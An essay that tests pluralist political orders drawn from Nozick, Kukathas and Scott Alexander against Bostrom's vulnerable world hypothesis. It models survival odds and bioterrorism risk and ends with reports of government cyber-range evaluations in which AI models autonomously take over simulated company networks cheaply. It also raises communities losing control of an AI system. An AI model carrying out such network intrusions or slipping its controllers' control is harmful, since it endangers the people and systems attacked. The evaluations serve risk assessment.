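# The stability of rule-based pluralist orders when AI makes catastrophic offense cheap

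## The pluralist framework and the vulnerable world hypothesis

A rule-based pluralist order is one in which many communities govern themselves and share only a small set of rules against harming or coercing one another. A monastery, a free port and a socialist commune could all belong to one without approving of each other. Philosophers in the liberal and libertarian traditions have developed several versions of the idea in response to people's disagreement about how to live.

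Such an order assumes, though its defenders rarely had reason to say so, that the other communities will survive whatever one community does wrong. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes the possibility that technology will one day make such assumptions false, for instance by putting mass destruction within reach of small groups. Artificial intelligence could do this by helping a community build a weapon it could never have built alone, or the community could lose control of the AI system itself. Either would count as catastrophic offense, meaning an act by one actor that could devastate all the communities.

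### Side constraints and the right to leave

The shared rules work as side constraints, a term that the American philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A side constraint is a limit on what anyone may do to others, whatever goal they are pursuing. People who instead treat the protection of rights as a goal will try to minimize the total number of violations, and will violate a right themselves whenever that prevents more violations elsewhere. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights". In his example, a mob is burning part of a town in anger over a crime. Officials could calm the mob by punishing a man they know to be innocent, and fewer people's rights would be violated. Officials who treat rights as side constraints may not do this. On Nozick's account, they first rule out every act that breaks the constraints and then choose the remaining act that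 best serves their goal.

The same reasoning applies to communities. Suppose that the enforcing agency, meaning whatever body or alliance upholds the shared rules, could prevent ten raids next year by seizing one peaceful community's harbor today. It should take the harbor if its task is to minimize raids and seizures, but it must look for another way if the rule against seizure is a side constraint. Nozick defends the stricter view by appealing to Kant's principle that people are ends and not merely means, and to the separateness of persons. When one person bears a loss so that others gain, there is no larger social being that gets both the loss and the gain.

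Nozick leaves two questions unsettled that matter greatly for catastrophic offense. The first is how far defensive force may go against the innocent. He says that a ban on aggression still allows force against a threat, even when the threatening party is innocent. But he only raises the hard cases, such as a man thrown down a well onto you or innocent people strapped to the front of an attacker's tanks, and admits to tiptoeing around them. A community that lost control of its AI system without malice would be a case of this sort. The second question is whether side constraints are absolute or may give way to avert "catastrophic moral horror", which Nozick says in a footnote he hopes largely to avoid. He could set it aside when writing about taxes and protection services, but anyone designing an order for communities that could each destroy the rest has to answer it.

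Side constraints protect communities and people against attack from outside, while the right to leave protects people against their own community. In Nozick's framework, a community may censor books, regulate sex or require equal sharing of income, and it need not let members opt out of the sharing while they stay. Members accepted the terms by joining, and they can go elsewhere.

### Nozick's framework for utopia

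In the last chapter of his book, Nozick builds a political order from that right. He begins with a thought experiment in which you imagine any world you would like to live in and fill it with inhabitants. Each of them has the same power as you, and may stay or leave for a world of their own imagining, whose inhabitants also have that power. Nozick calls a world an "association" if all its rational inhabitants are free to leave, and an "east-berlin" if some are not.

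Nozick argues that an association *A* is stable only if it contains no smaller group *S* whose members would each be better off in an association made up of *S* alone, since they would otherwise secede. A tyrant's association fails this condition because his subjects would do better in the same world without him and would leave together to found it. Associations also compete for members, much as firms compete for workers, and Nozick concludes that each person would receive the value of what they contribute, unless everyone in a given world agrees on some other principle of division. He calls the argument intuitive and overly simple, and concedes that his conditions are not strong enough to guarantee that any stable group exists.

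This model has no war. One association can affect another only by attracting some of its members, so an aggressor would have nobody left to conquer. Nozick lists four ways the real world differs. People cannot create the neighbors they want. Finding out about other communities and moving to them takes money and effort. Some communities will keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. And real communities "impinge upon one another", so they must deal with foreign relations, self-defense and disputes. This last difference matters more for the present subject than the other three combined, but Nozick gives it only one short entry.

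Nozick gives two main reasons for trying the framework anyway. First, people differ too much for one kind of community to suit them all. He lists several dozen people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, the Buddha and Frank Sinatra, and asks what single society would be best for all of them. Second, even if one kind of society were best for everyone, nobody knows enough to design it by thought alone. He prefers what he calls a filter device, in which many groups, including "visionaries and crackpots, maniacs and saints", try out their ideas. People leave the communities that go badly, and the remaining ones improve by copying and competing with each other.

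Nozick's filter argument works only if other communities survive a failed experiment and can learn from it, a condition he does not discuss. A commune that cannot feed itself loses its members, and other communities can learn from its failure. But if a community's failed experiment is an engineered epidemic, it may also kill the people elsewhere who would have learned from it.

Nozick does discuss communities that would impose their vision by force, and he distinguishes three kinds of utopian. An existential utopian wants a certain pattern of community to exist for those who choose it. A missionary utopian hopes to persuade everyone to adopt the pattern but will not force them. An imperialistic utopian is willing to use force, and will oppose the framework as long as anyone disagrees. Nozick provides a central authority to guard against this last kind. Its major role is to stop communities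 from invading others and seizing their people or property. It would also judge disputes that communities cannot settle peacefully and enforce each individual's right to leave. He equates this arrangement with the minimal state, which does little more than protect people against force, theft and fraud. He leaves open what form the authority should take. He also does not discuss how to control an authority strong enough for the job, saying that he has nothing to add to the existing literature on federations and checks and balances. Elsewhere in the book, he considers the separate question of when people may forbid acts that only risk harm.

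### Two archipelagos and their guards

Later writers have pictured a similar order as a group of islands. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas (2003), in *The liberal archipelago*, makes freedom of association the fundamental principle of a free society. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains that the liberal society is the sea in this image and the associations are the islands. The society is liberal because people can form islands and move between them, even if an island is thoroughly illiberal inside. Most liberals would call freedom of association and exit necessary for a liberal society, but Norton finds Kukathas unusual in thinking them sufficient. Critics object that a formal right to leave does little for people who lack the means to leave or have never learned enough to judge the life they were born into.

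For security, the more pressing question is who polices relations between jurisdictions, and Kukathas assumes very little authority at that level. He describes jurisdictions that compete and overlap, with no ranking of superior and subordinate authorities. Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005) notes that he clearly sympathizes with some forms of anarchism but does not rule out every role for the state. It is hard to see who in such a world would have the duty to stop a dangerous jurisdiction, other than neighbors who managed to act together in time. In an earlier lecture, Kukathas (2001) ascribed two beliefs to libertarians: that individuals are entitled to live as they choose without interference, and that order will still prevail through market coordination. Cheap catastrophic offense does not affect the first belief, but it puts the second in doubt, because markets coordinate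 people who want to trade and have no obvious way to restrain someone who wants to destroy.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), assumes a much stronger guard. In his story, a wizard reveals an unsettled archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to found a colony. Conservatives, social-justice activists, Objectivists and dieters sail off to live by their own charters. The wizard then sets up a united government, UniGov, and every community contributes to its joint military. At first the military's only job is to crush invaders, but UniGov soon takes on more. If some communities emit so much carbon that warming threatens the others, UniGov orders them to stop and sends the military if they refuse. It prevents communities from broadcasting unwanted media at each other. It flies anyone who asks to another island for free, and destroys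 any city that tries to stop people from leaving. It also regulates child-rearing and requires every child to take a class about the other islands and how to reach them.

Alexander sees a likeness to Nozick's utopia, and UniGov does resemble Nozick's central authority, but its power over carbon goes further. UniGov stops the emitting communities because their ordinary business endangers others, even though they have attacked nobody. This is much closer to the power needed to prevent catastrophic offense. But carbon builds up over decades, so UniGov has time to measure it, issue an order and send troops. The release of a pathogen may leave no time for those steps.

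He also describes a problem that any guard would face in defining harm. Under a strict principle, government may act only against violence and theft. A loose principle also lets it act against indirect harms, but he argues that this brings back the old struggles to control other people's lives, because almost any way of living harms somebody indirectly. A community that keeps a dangerous virus in a freezer, or trains an AI system it does not understand, has so far neither hurt nor robbed anyone, so a guard bound by the strict principle must wait. The loose principle would let the guard step in, but the same argument would justify acting against many other things.

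Alexander calls the story a pure case to compare the real world against. He doubts that it offers a practical solution, because no empty frontier remains and few Americans use the exit rights they already have. The story is also limited as a plan because it starts with a founder who has unlimited power and no wish to rule, so it avoids the problem of how to control the guard, which Nozick also set aside.

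### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom starts from technology, comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

Bostrom's main illustration, "easy nukes", changes one fact of history. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, after reading that Lord Rutherford had dismissed useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had needed only some glass, a metal object and a battery.

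If Szilard hides his reasons for wanting his colleagues to stop publishing, they have little cause to do so, and if he explains them, he spreads the secret. Even if he persuades President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics and close the university departments, some of the dismissed physicists guess the reason, somebody talks, and scientists abroad make the discovery for themselves. After the first cities burn, the government tries to control the materials. Civilization can hardly do without metal, but police can confiscate glass and batteries, except for what people have hidden. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, people flee the cities, informers and constant surveillance reach into every home, and the authorities may execute anyone caught with forbidden materials on the spot. In the pessimistic version, factions wage nuclear civil wars until society is too poor to build another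 bomb, but the knowledge of how to build one survives and can be used again once society recovers.

Bostrom's example is loaded because he chose ingredients found in every house. The real bomb needed an ingredient that few could produce, and when he wrote, only nine states had nuclear weapons, which he credits partly to treaties and anti-proliferation work. The example does show that nothing in the process of discovery guarantees that a weapon will require such a scarce ingredient, though under the physics of 1933 the bomb happened to require one.

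The hypothesis itself is more exact than the story. If technological development continues, it will at some point yield capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely". The only way out is for civilization to leave, to a sufficient degree, what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines that condition by three features:

- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States lack the surveillance and the means of interception to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to carry out an illegal act, even an act that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
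- Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems or protect what everyone shares, above all where vital national security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motivations. Many actors largely follow their own interest in money, power, status or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

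Bostrom also defines devastation, as a destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts over a decade. With some eight billion people alive, the first threshold is about 1.2 billion deaths. He chose thresholds short of human extinction because he wants to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies, and many people would accept those remedies to prevent something far less severe than extinction.

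Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities into four types. In Type-1 ("easy nukes"), a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. In Type-2a ("safe first strike"), powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do it, as when the side that attacks first escapes retaliation. In Type-2b ("worse global warming"), a great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage that adds up to devastation. In Type-0 ("surprising strangelets", named for a hypothetical physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into strange matter), a technology carries a hidden risk, and its users cause devastation by bad luck even though they coordinated well and thought the benefits outweighed the costs.

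A Type-1 vulnerability depends on both how easy a weapon is to make and how destructive it is. Bostrom imagines a semi-skilled team of five that needs a year to make one. If the weapon is a single bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive and the world might not count as vulnerable. If it is a disease that can kill billions from a single release, he expects civilization to fall within a few years. A weapon that destroys only one city at a time is also enough if almost anyone can make it. If, purely for illustration, one person in ten million would use such a weapon, a population of eight billion would include 800 such people.

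A Type-2a vulnerability can exist without anyone who wants to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom supposes that the scientists of the Manhattan Project had found a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and that they needed ten more years to settle the question. They would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would not wait. Communities racing to build a powerful but poorly understood AI system would face the same choice, even if everyone involved had ordinary motives.

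Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false. His caution is right. The hypothesis is that the urn contains a black ball, with no date for when it will be drawn, so no run of good luck could refute it, and little could confirm it without a particular technology in view. Bostrom adds that a vulnerability can close again if protective technology catches up, and that a vulnerable world need not be a doomed one. Four changes could in principle stabilize it: restricting technology, narrowing the range of human motives, far stronger preventive policing (he considers surveillance on a very large scale), and effective global governance. He expects little from the first two.

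### What a pluralist order keeps of the default condition

A pluralist order deliberately preserves one of Bostrom's three features, diverse motivations, in full. It is meant to protect variety in religion, work, family and politics, and no defender of the idea wants to shelter the apocalyptic residual. But an order that lets people found communities without first judging their aims has no way to screen out dangerous people when they found one. Narrowing the range of human motives, one of Bostrom's four ways to stabilize the world, would abolish the variety that the order exists to protect.

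Preventive policing also remains limited in a pluralist order, though not to the same degree everywhere. Nozick's framework lets a community watch its own members day and night if they have agreed to it. But the order cannot require every community to do so without changing its character, so the level of policing will vary from place to place. The laxest community capable of catastrophic offense matters most, since a pathogen that escapes there can spread to the others. Free movement makes this worse, because anyone who wants to avoid close policing has the right to move to a community with less of it.

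The versions differ on global governance. Kukathas's archipelago leaves the capacity for it almost as limited as it is now. Nozick's and Alexander's orders each provide a common authority with the power to defeat an aggressor, which the present world lacks. Bostrom asks only for a *sufficient* exit from the default condition, so these two orders might in principle pass his test against some dangers. UniGov, for example, could readily address worse global warming. But its army was founded to defeat invasions, and the threat from easy nukes comes from a few people in a kitchen who are not invading anyone.

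### Three ways such an order can fail

The most obvious failure is devastation. One capable actor, meaning any person, group or community with the means of catastrophic offense, uses those means or loses control of them, and the damage reaches everyone. The right to leave does not protect people from this, because it depends on there being a better community beyond the bad one's reach, and catastrophic offense can reach every community.

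Conquest by one member is a different outcome, since most people may survive it. A community that gains a decisive weapon, or an AI system that serves as one, could defeat the other communities and the enforcing agency before they could respond. Nozick's imperialistic utopians would want this for its own sake. A community with no wish to rule anyone might do it out of fear that a neighbor was about to strike first. A member could also conquer the rest without a war by quietly gaining control of the enforcing agency, which the other members' contributions help support.

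A pluralist order can also survive both dangers but become the uniform rule it was meant to avoid. *Two constructions of libertarianism* (Kukathas 2009) describes how a concern for freedom can lead to this outcome. In a "Union of Liberty", communities must meet rigorous standards of voluntariness, while a "Federation of Liberty" sets no such test. The Union can end up under a strong authority with little respect for dissenting moral traditions, including some libertarian ones, and Kukathas finds the Federation arguably preferable. Fear that a community might be developing a catastrophic weapon would give an enforcing agency a more urgent reason to inspect communities than doubt about whether their members had consented.

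The agency can gain some powers without the order failing in this way. A ban on making certain pathogens, for example, barely changes life in the monastery or the commune. The order has failed when the agency's demands determine how people live inside their communities, or when those demands are so alike everywhere that moving from one island to another changes nothing. It is hard to say in advance where that line falls. The other two dangers, devastation and conquest, create the pressure to cross it, because the measures that best prevent them also give the agency its reach. People who object to such measures now may come to accept them. Bostrom presumes that even people deeply suspicious of government surveillance would favor a large increase in it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. The members of a pluralist order could reach uniform rule this way,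 agreeing to each step even though no community wanted the result.

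## Estimating how long an order of many capable communities would last

How much a pluralist order should give up to prevent devastation depends on how likely devastation is. Nobody can measure that probability directly, but a simple model lets us calculate how safe each community would have to be for the whole order to last.

### A survival model

Suppose that an order contains N capable actors, and that each has the same probability p of committing catastrophic offense in any given year, whether on purpose or by losing control of something dangerous. Suppose also that they act independently and that a single such act ends the order. In one year, a given actor does no catastrophic harm with probability 1 − p, and the same is true of all N actors with probability (1 − p)^N. The order survives T years only if this happens T times in a row, so its chance of survival is:

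(1 − p)^(NT) ≈ e^(−NpT)

The approximation is good whenever p is small. The probability of survival then depends only on the product NpT, so a thousand communities face the same danger in one century as one community does in 100,000 years.

Let N be 1,000 and p be 1 in 10,000. One community would have a 99 per cent chance of getting through a century without a catastrophe. But for all thousand together, the annual hazard (the probability of a catastrophe in a given year if none has happened before) is 9.5 per cent, and the order has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a century. The table keeps p fixed and varies N.

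| Capable communities | Annual hazard | Time until a catastrophe is as likely as not | Chance of lasting a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 693 years | 90% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 69 years | 37% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 7 years | 0.005% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 8 months | effectively zero |

For a thousand communities to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century, NpT must be about 0.105, so p must be about 1 in a million per year. Each community would have to be about a hundred times safer than in the example.

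### Sotos's estimate for biotechnology

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos 2017) applies the same formula to whole civilizations, partly to explain why astronomers have found no sign of any but ours. E is the number of people, groups or states that control a means of ending civilization, and P is the yearly probability that each of them sets it off for any reason, including hatred, mental illness, incompetence and bad design. The median survival time is then about 0.7/(EP) years, and the mean is always below 1/(EP).

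Sotos puts E, the number of people who could end civilization, at about 2 today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. He expects biotechnology to raise it. As a stand-in for the number of people who could exploit some future genetic technique, he counted the names on articles that the medical database PubMed indexed under "genetic techniques" between 2008 and 2015. There were about 1.56 million, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more articles. If a million people could end civilization, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in a year, the median survival time would be about 700 years. It would be the same for ten thousand people who each had a one-in-ten-million chance. In both cases the chance of catastrophe reaches 1 per cent after ten years. If E grows by 1 per cent a year, a median of 600 years falls to about 190.

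The formula is sound, given its assumptions, but the inputs are weak. Writing papers on genetic techniques does not make someone able to end civilization, and Sotos himself says that far fewer people engineer organisms. His values for P are illustrations that he did not derive from data, and the historical record is too short to provide better ones. He counts two nuclear actors, which over about 75 years amounts to 150 actor-years without a catastrophe. By the usual statistical rule, such a record rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only values of P above about 2 per cent a year, which is some 20,000 times the level that a thousand communities would need.

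### Counting persons instead of communities

If one trained person can do the damage, N has to count people, and the key quantity is the size of Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual". Bostrom finds it plausible that no punishment would deter this group and that it includes more than one person in a million, which would be more than 8,000 of eight billion people.

Members of the residual are dangerous only if they also have the means. If the residual is as common among capable people as among everyone else, 100,000 capable people would include an expected 0.1 members of it, with about a 90 per cent chance of including none. Sotos's 180,000 regular authors would already exceed that number. Keeping the same odds over a century would require fewer capable people at any one time, because new people keep acquiring the skill. If each person keeps it for 25 years, four sets of people hold it over the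 century, so only 25,000 could hold it at once.

Bostrom offers no data for the figure of one in a million. He argues that human character is so varied that, for almost any act, however self-defeating, some small fraction of people would do it, whether out of ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusion or mere curiosity. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organization GovAI, gives a more detailed estimate of the danger from individuals or very small groups who might engineer a virus, based on case studies, interviews and surveys. Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people are able to do so, with a 90 per cent range from 23,000 to 405,000. Among people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, he estimates that about 0.3 in a million would try in a given year. For people with only a bachelor's degree in science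 or engineering, the rate is a tenth of that.

The resulting chance of an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people is 0.15 per cent a year. Righetti expects this to rise to about 1 per cent if future AI systems give enough help with laboratory work and planning and nobody takes countermeasures. Six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting, reviewed the work. Their median estimates were somewhat lower, at 0.1 per cent rather than 0.15 and 0.6 per cent rather than 1. The chance of a century without such an epidemic is 86 per cent if the annual risk is 0.15 per cent, and 37 per cent if it is 1 per cent.

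Most of these epidemics would fall far short of devastation. Righetti's central estimate is 2.5 million deaths if an outbreak takes hold, compared with the 1.2 billion in Bostrom's definition, so the hazard that matters for an order's survival must be lower than the hazard of an epidemic. In his estimate, AI assistance increases the number of able people elevenfold, to 981,000, while the yearly risk per able person falls from roughly 2 in 100 million to 1 in 100 million. The total risk still rises because so many more people can act.

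### Whether a smaller residual would help

Bostrom argues that halving the number of dangerous people, the "apocalyptic residual", might reduce the risk from easily available weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive a new technology would be. If it lets an average individual kill at least a million people, he considers it roughly equally likely that the figure is one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. Devastation on the scale of 1.2 billion deaths would then take about 1,200, 120, 12, two or one attackers, respectively. If all 8,000 members of the residual had the weapon and used it, cutting their number to 4,000 would not prevent devastation in any of these cases.

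Halving helps only if the number of attackers needed is between 4,000 and 8,000. Bostrom treats that number as equally likely to fall in any of several orders of magnitude. A factor of two covers about 0.3 of one order of magnitude, so the chance that the number is in this range is 10 per cent if the estimate spans three orders of magnitude and 5 per cent if it spans six.

The argument depends on the weapon being available to almost everyone. If only 100,000 people are capable, the expected number of dangerous ones is 0.1, and halving that number cuts the chance that there is at least one from 9.5 to 4.9 per cent. Bostrom similarly thinks that closer screening of applicants could make a meaningful difference in the first years of a technology, when only specialists in certain laboratories can use it. So efforts to reduce the number of people with destructive motives are worth much more while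 few people have the means.

### Doubt about the value of p

The survival model takes p as known, but uncertainty about p changes the answer a great deal. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that p is zero, perhaps because the feared technology turns out not to work, and a 50 per cent chance that it is 1 in 10,000. With a thousand communities, the order then has about a 50 per cent chance of lasting a century, almost entirely because p might be zero. Putting the average of the two values, 1 in 20,000, into the formula would instead give a chance of less than 1 per cent.

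Sotos says that allowing P to vary around its mean would lower the chance of survival. This is true if P varies between actors. With a thousand actors whose P averages 1 in 1,000, the chance of surviving the first year is 37 per cent if all are alike, and zero if 999 are harmless and one is certain to act. But if all actors share a single P and we are unsure of its value, that uncertainty raises the chance of survival, as in the example of the two possibilities.

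The members of an order in this position would also learn from its survival. After thirty years without a catastrophe, the probability that p is zero would have risen from 50 to about 95 per cent, and the hazard for the following year would have fallen from 4.8 to about 0.5 per cent. People could reasonably relax if the technology had stayed the same, but a new and easier weapon would make most of that experience irrelevant.

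The assumption of independence needs a similar correction. A war or a violent ideology could drive many communities to dangerous acts in the same year. For a given average p, this clustering improves the odds of survival, because the order ends whether a bad year brings one catastrophic act or several. But if each weapon can destroy only one city, clustering is much more dangerous, since a society that could recover from one attack a decade might not recover from ten at once. Bostrom expects the first such attack to draw attention to the idea and encourage others.

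### Accidents and misjudgment

A catastrophe can happen even if no one wants one. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers agents who all want the common good and disagree only about whether a particular initiative would serve it. In one example, any of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks it would do more good than harm and goes ahead, and the temperature falls for everyone. In a real case from the paper, many people in Australia could have introduced wild rabbits, and in 1859 a grazier, Thomas Austin, did so, thinking that a few could do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

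In their model, an initiative has a true value V that no agent knows. Each agent's estimate is V plus a random error, and the agent acts if the estimate is positive. When V is negative, one agent wrongly goes ahead with probability 1 − F(−V), where F is the cumulative distribution of the errors. At least one of N agents goes ahead with probability 1 − F(−V)^N. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1. One agent then makes the mistake 16 per cent of the time, but the chance that at least one does is about 50 per cent with four agents and 97 per cent with twenty. With a thousand communities, the risk is high even for a much worse project. If V is −3, each community would wrongly go ahead only about once in 740 times, but the chance that at least one would is 74 per cent.

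Better motives do not solve this problem, since everyone in the model already has good ones. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents share their data and reasoning, or that each discount its own optimism. An agent's decision to proceed makes a difference only when all the others have declined, so each should ask how good the initiative is likely to be if everyone else has judged it worse. In one version of the model, two agents do best if each acts only when its estimate is above 0.54, and four agents do best with a threshold of 1. Communities could follow such a rule without a central guard. But the model assumes that all agents value the same things. Communities in a pluralist order often will not, and they have less reason to defer to neighbors whose aims they reject.

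The curse also works in reverse when any single agent can block an initiative, as each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can. An order that needed every community's consent to ban a dangerous project would have this problem, because one mistaken refusal among a thousand communities would defeat the ban.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to any general rule against acting alone. It says that even the paper it responds to concedes that history does not support such a rule. This is a good reason not to restrict ordinary experiments, including the experiments in living that Nozick's filter requires. It is a weaker reason not to restrict catastrophic offense, because the historical record includes only mistakes that someone survived to write about.

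### What pluralism does to N and p

Whether self-government raises N depends on how much organization a catastrophe requires. If it requires a laboratory, a staff and a large budget, the capable actors are mostly communities. If every community had these means and p were 1 in 10,000, a world of 200 communities would have a 14 per cent chance of lasting a century, and a world of 1,000 would have a 0.005 per cent chance. If one trained person is enough, dividing the world into more communities does not raise N.

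*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) compares these two cases for biological attacks. It models an attack as a chain of steps, where stronger actors are more likely to succeed at each step but weaker actors are far more numerous. In the model, the likely perpetrator is a powerful actor when the chain is long, but weaker actors quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls. Pluralism therefore adds most to N while attacks are difficult, and less once individuals can carry them out alone.

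Free movement affects p as well. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, its members would seldom meet by chance, and few could assemble even the five-person team of Bostrom's examples. But if people are free to found communities, these members could found one together, which would give them partners, money and privacy. Suppose that 999 communities each have a p of 1 in a million and one community of extremists has a p of 5 per cent. The order's chance of lasting a century falls from 90 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. The extremists might be easier to watch in one place than scattered among strangers, provided that somebody has the right to watch them.

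However, a pluralist order should produce fewer grievances, because people who can leave a community they hate and live elsewhere by their own rules have less reason to take revenge on it or fight over who governs it. Of the motives on Bostrom's list, this might weaken revenge and some ideological hatred, but it would do little about delusion, extortion or curiosity. If such grievances account for half of p, removing them all would offset a doubling in the number of independent deciders. They would have to account for 80 per cent of p to offset a fivefold increase. Nobody seems to have measured their share, and even a large reduction in the average would not help much if one community remained as dangerous as the extremists in the example.

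### Doubts about the trend and the record of past attempts

All these calculations matter only if the means of catastrophic offense spread. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a reply to Bostrom, doubts that they are spreading. He had yet to see a data series for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes or computer hacking that supported the common claim that small groups can do ever more damage. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who held that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who helped develop both the unilateralist's curse and the model of steps. Sandberg found that weapons grew rapidly more lethal up to the hydrogen bomb, but that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles were about equally lethal per dollar. The heavier weapons also needed large support teams, and he found no strong trend in the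 damage that small actors do.

Hanson's argument counts against the claim that the danger has been growing steadily. It does less to undermine Bostrom's hypothesis, which requires only one sufficiently bad discovery. Nobody could have predicted the atomic bomb from a 1930 chart of explosives. Hanson was also writing before the present generation of AI systems. He warns too that extreme cases make bad law, but this applies in both directions, because in some extreme but unlikely scenarios more government causes the disaster.

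The record of groups that sought weapons of mass destruction is more reassuring, though it can be read two ways. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them. Righetti notes that Aum failed several times to produce biological agents and turned to the nerve gas sarin instead. He also cites a database of 581 terrorist attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, of which 263 succeeded. Among individuals who sought biological agents, 10 out of 48 succeeded. These rates are probably too high, since failed attempts are harder to observe. Obtaining an agent is still a long way from killing large numbers of people with it. Righetti estimates that of those who would spend a month on such a project, about a third would continue for three months and only 4 per cent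 for two years.

One reading is that very few people want to destroy civilization. If some 8,000 people were always ready to do it, one might expect more serious attempts by now, even clumsy ones. The other reading is that such people exist but lack the means. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* takes this view. It attributes the rarity and weakness of past bioterrorism mostly to technological limits, and holds that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if they could. The case of Aum fits the second reading better, because the cult had the intention and put real effort into it but failed at the technical work. The small number of comparable groups fits the first, although people with no realistic plan may never begin, and so would not appear in a database.

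An estimate of N that counted only individuals would miss states and organized groups, which already have the staff and money that lone attackers lack. They may therefore become capable well before a weapon is simple enough for one person to make. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* argues that discussion of AI and biology dwells too much on homemade pandemics. It cites an article by Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, who complain that the focus on a lone terrorist with a virus leaves states and organized groups "dangerously under-examined".

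## Checking whether AI has made catastrophic offense cheap

In 2018, Hanson doubted that small groups could do ever more damage, but AI systems could then do little skilled work on their own. Whether they have since made catastrophic offense cheap depends on several conditions, some of which can hold without the others. An AI system may be able to do the hardest part of an attack while only its developer can use it. If other people obtain it, they may still lack something else the attack requires, such as a laboratory. A system may also do damage that nobody wanted, in which case the resources an attack requires hardly matter. Researchers have measured how well AI systems break into computer networks and, to a lesser extent, how much they help with biological work. Nobody has measured how likely either capability is to lead to devastation, so any claim about that likelihood is an inference.

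### Breaking into computer networks

Many of the public measurements come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. In one of its tests, The Last Ones, an AI system starts with a foothold in a simulated company network and must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first success, in April 2026, by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

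By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* This is weak evidence that the newer version is more capable, since two equally capable models could easily score three and six in ten attempts. But the newer version also completed a second test, Cooling Tower, which involves operational technology (the computers that run physical equipment). It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed that test before.

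AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which means nearly sixfold growth each year. Three months earlier it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or less than threefold growth each year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but AISI can no longer tell by how much, because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

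The two simulated networks had no defenders and did not penalise models for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It then built harder tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) covers the hardest so far, a company network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models received a goal and had to work out how to reach it. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95 per cent confidence, a true success rate above about 78 per cent under the same conditions.

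AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The attack was cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose median run took about 15 hours, and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

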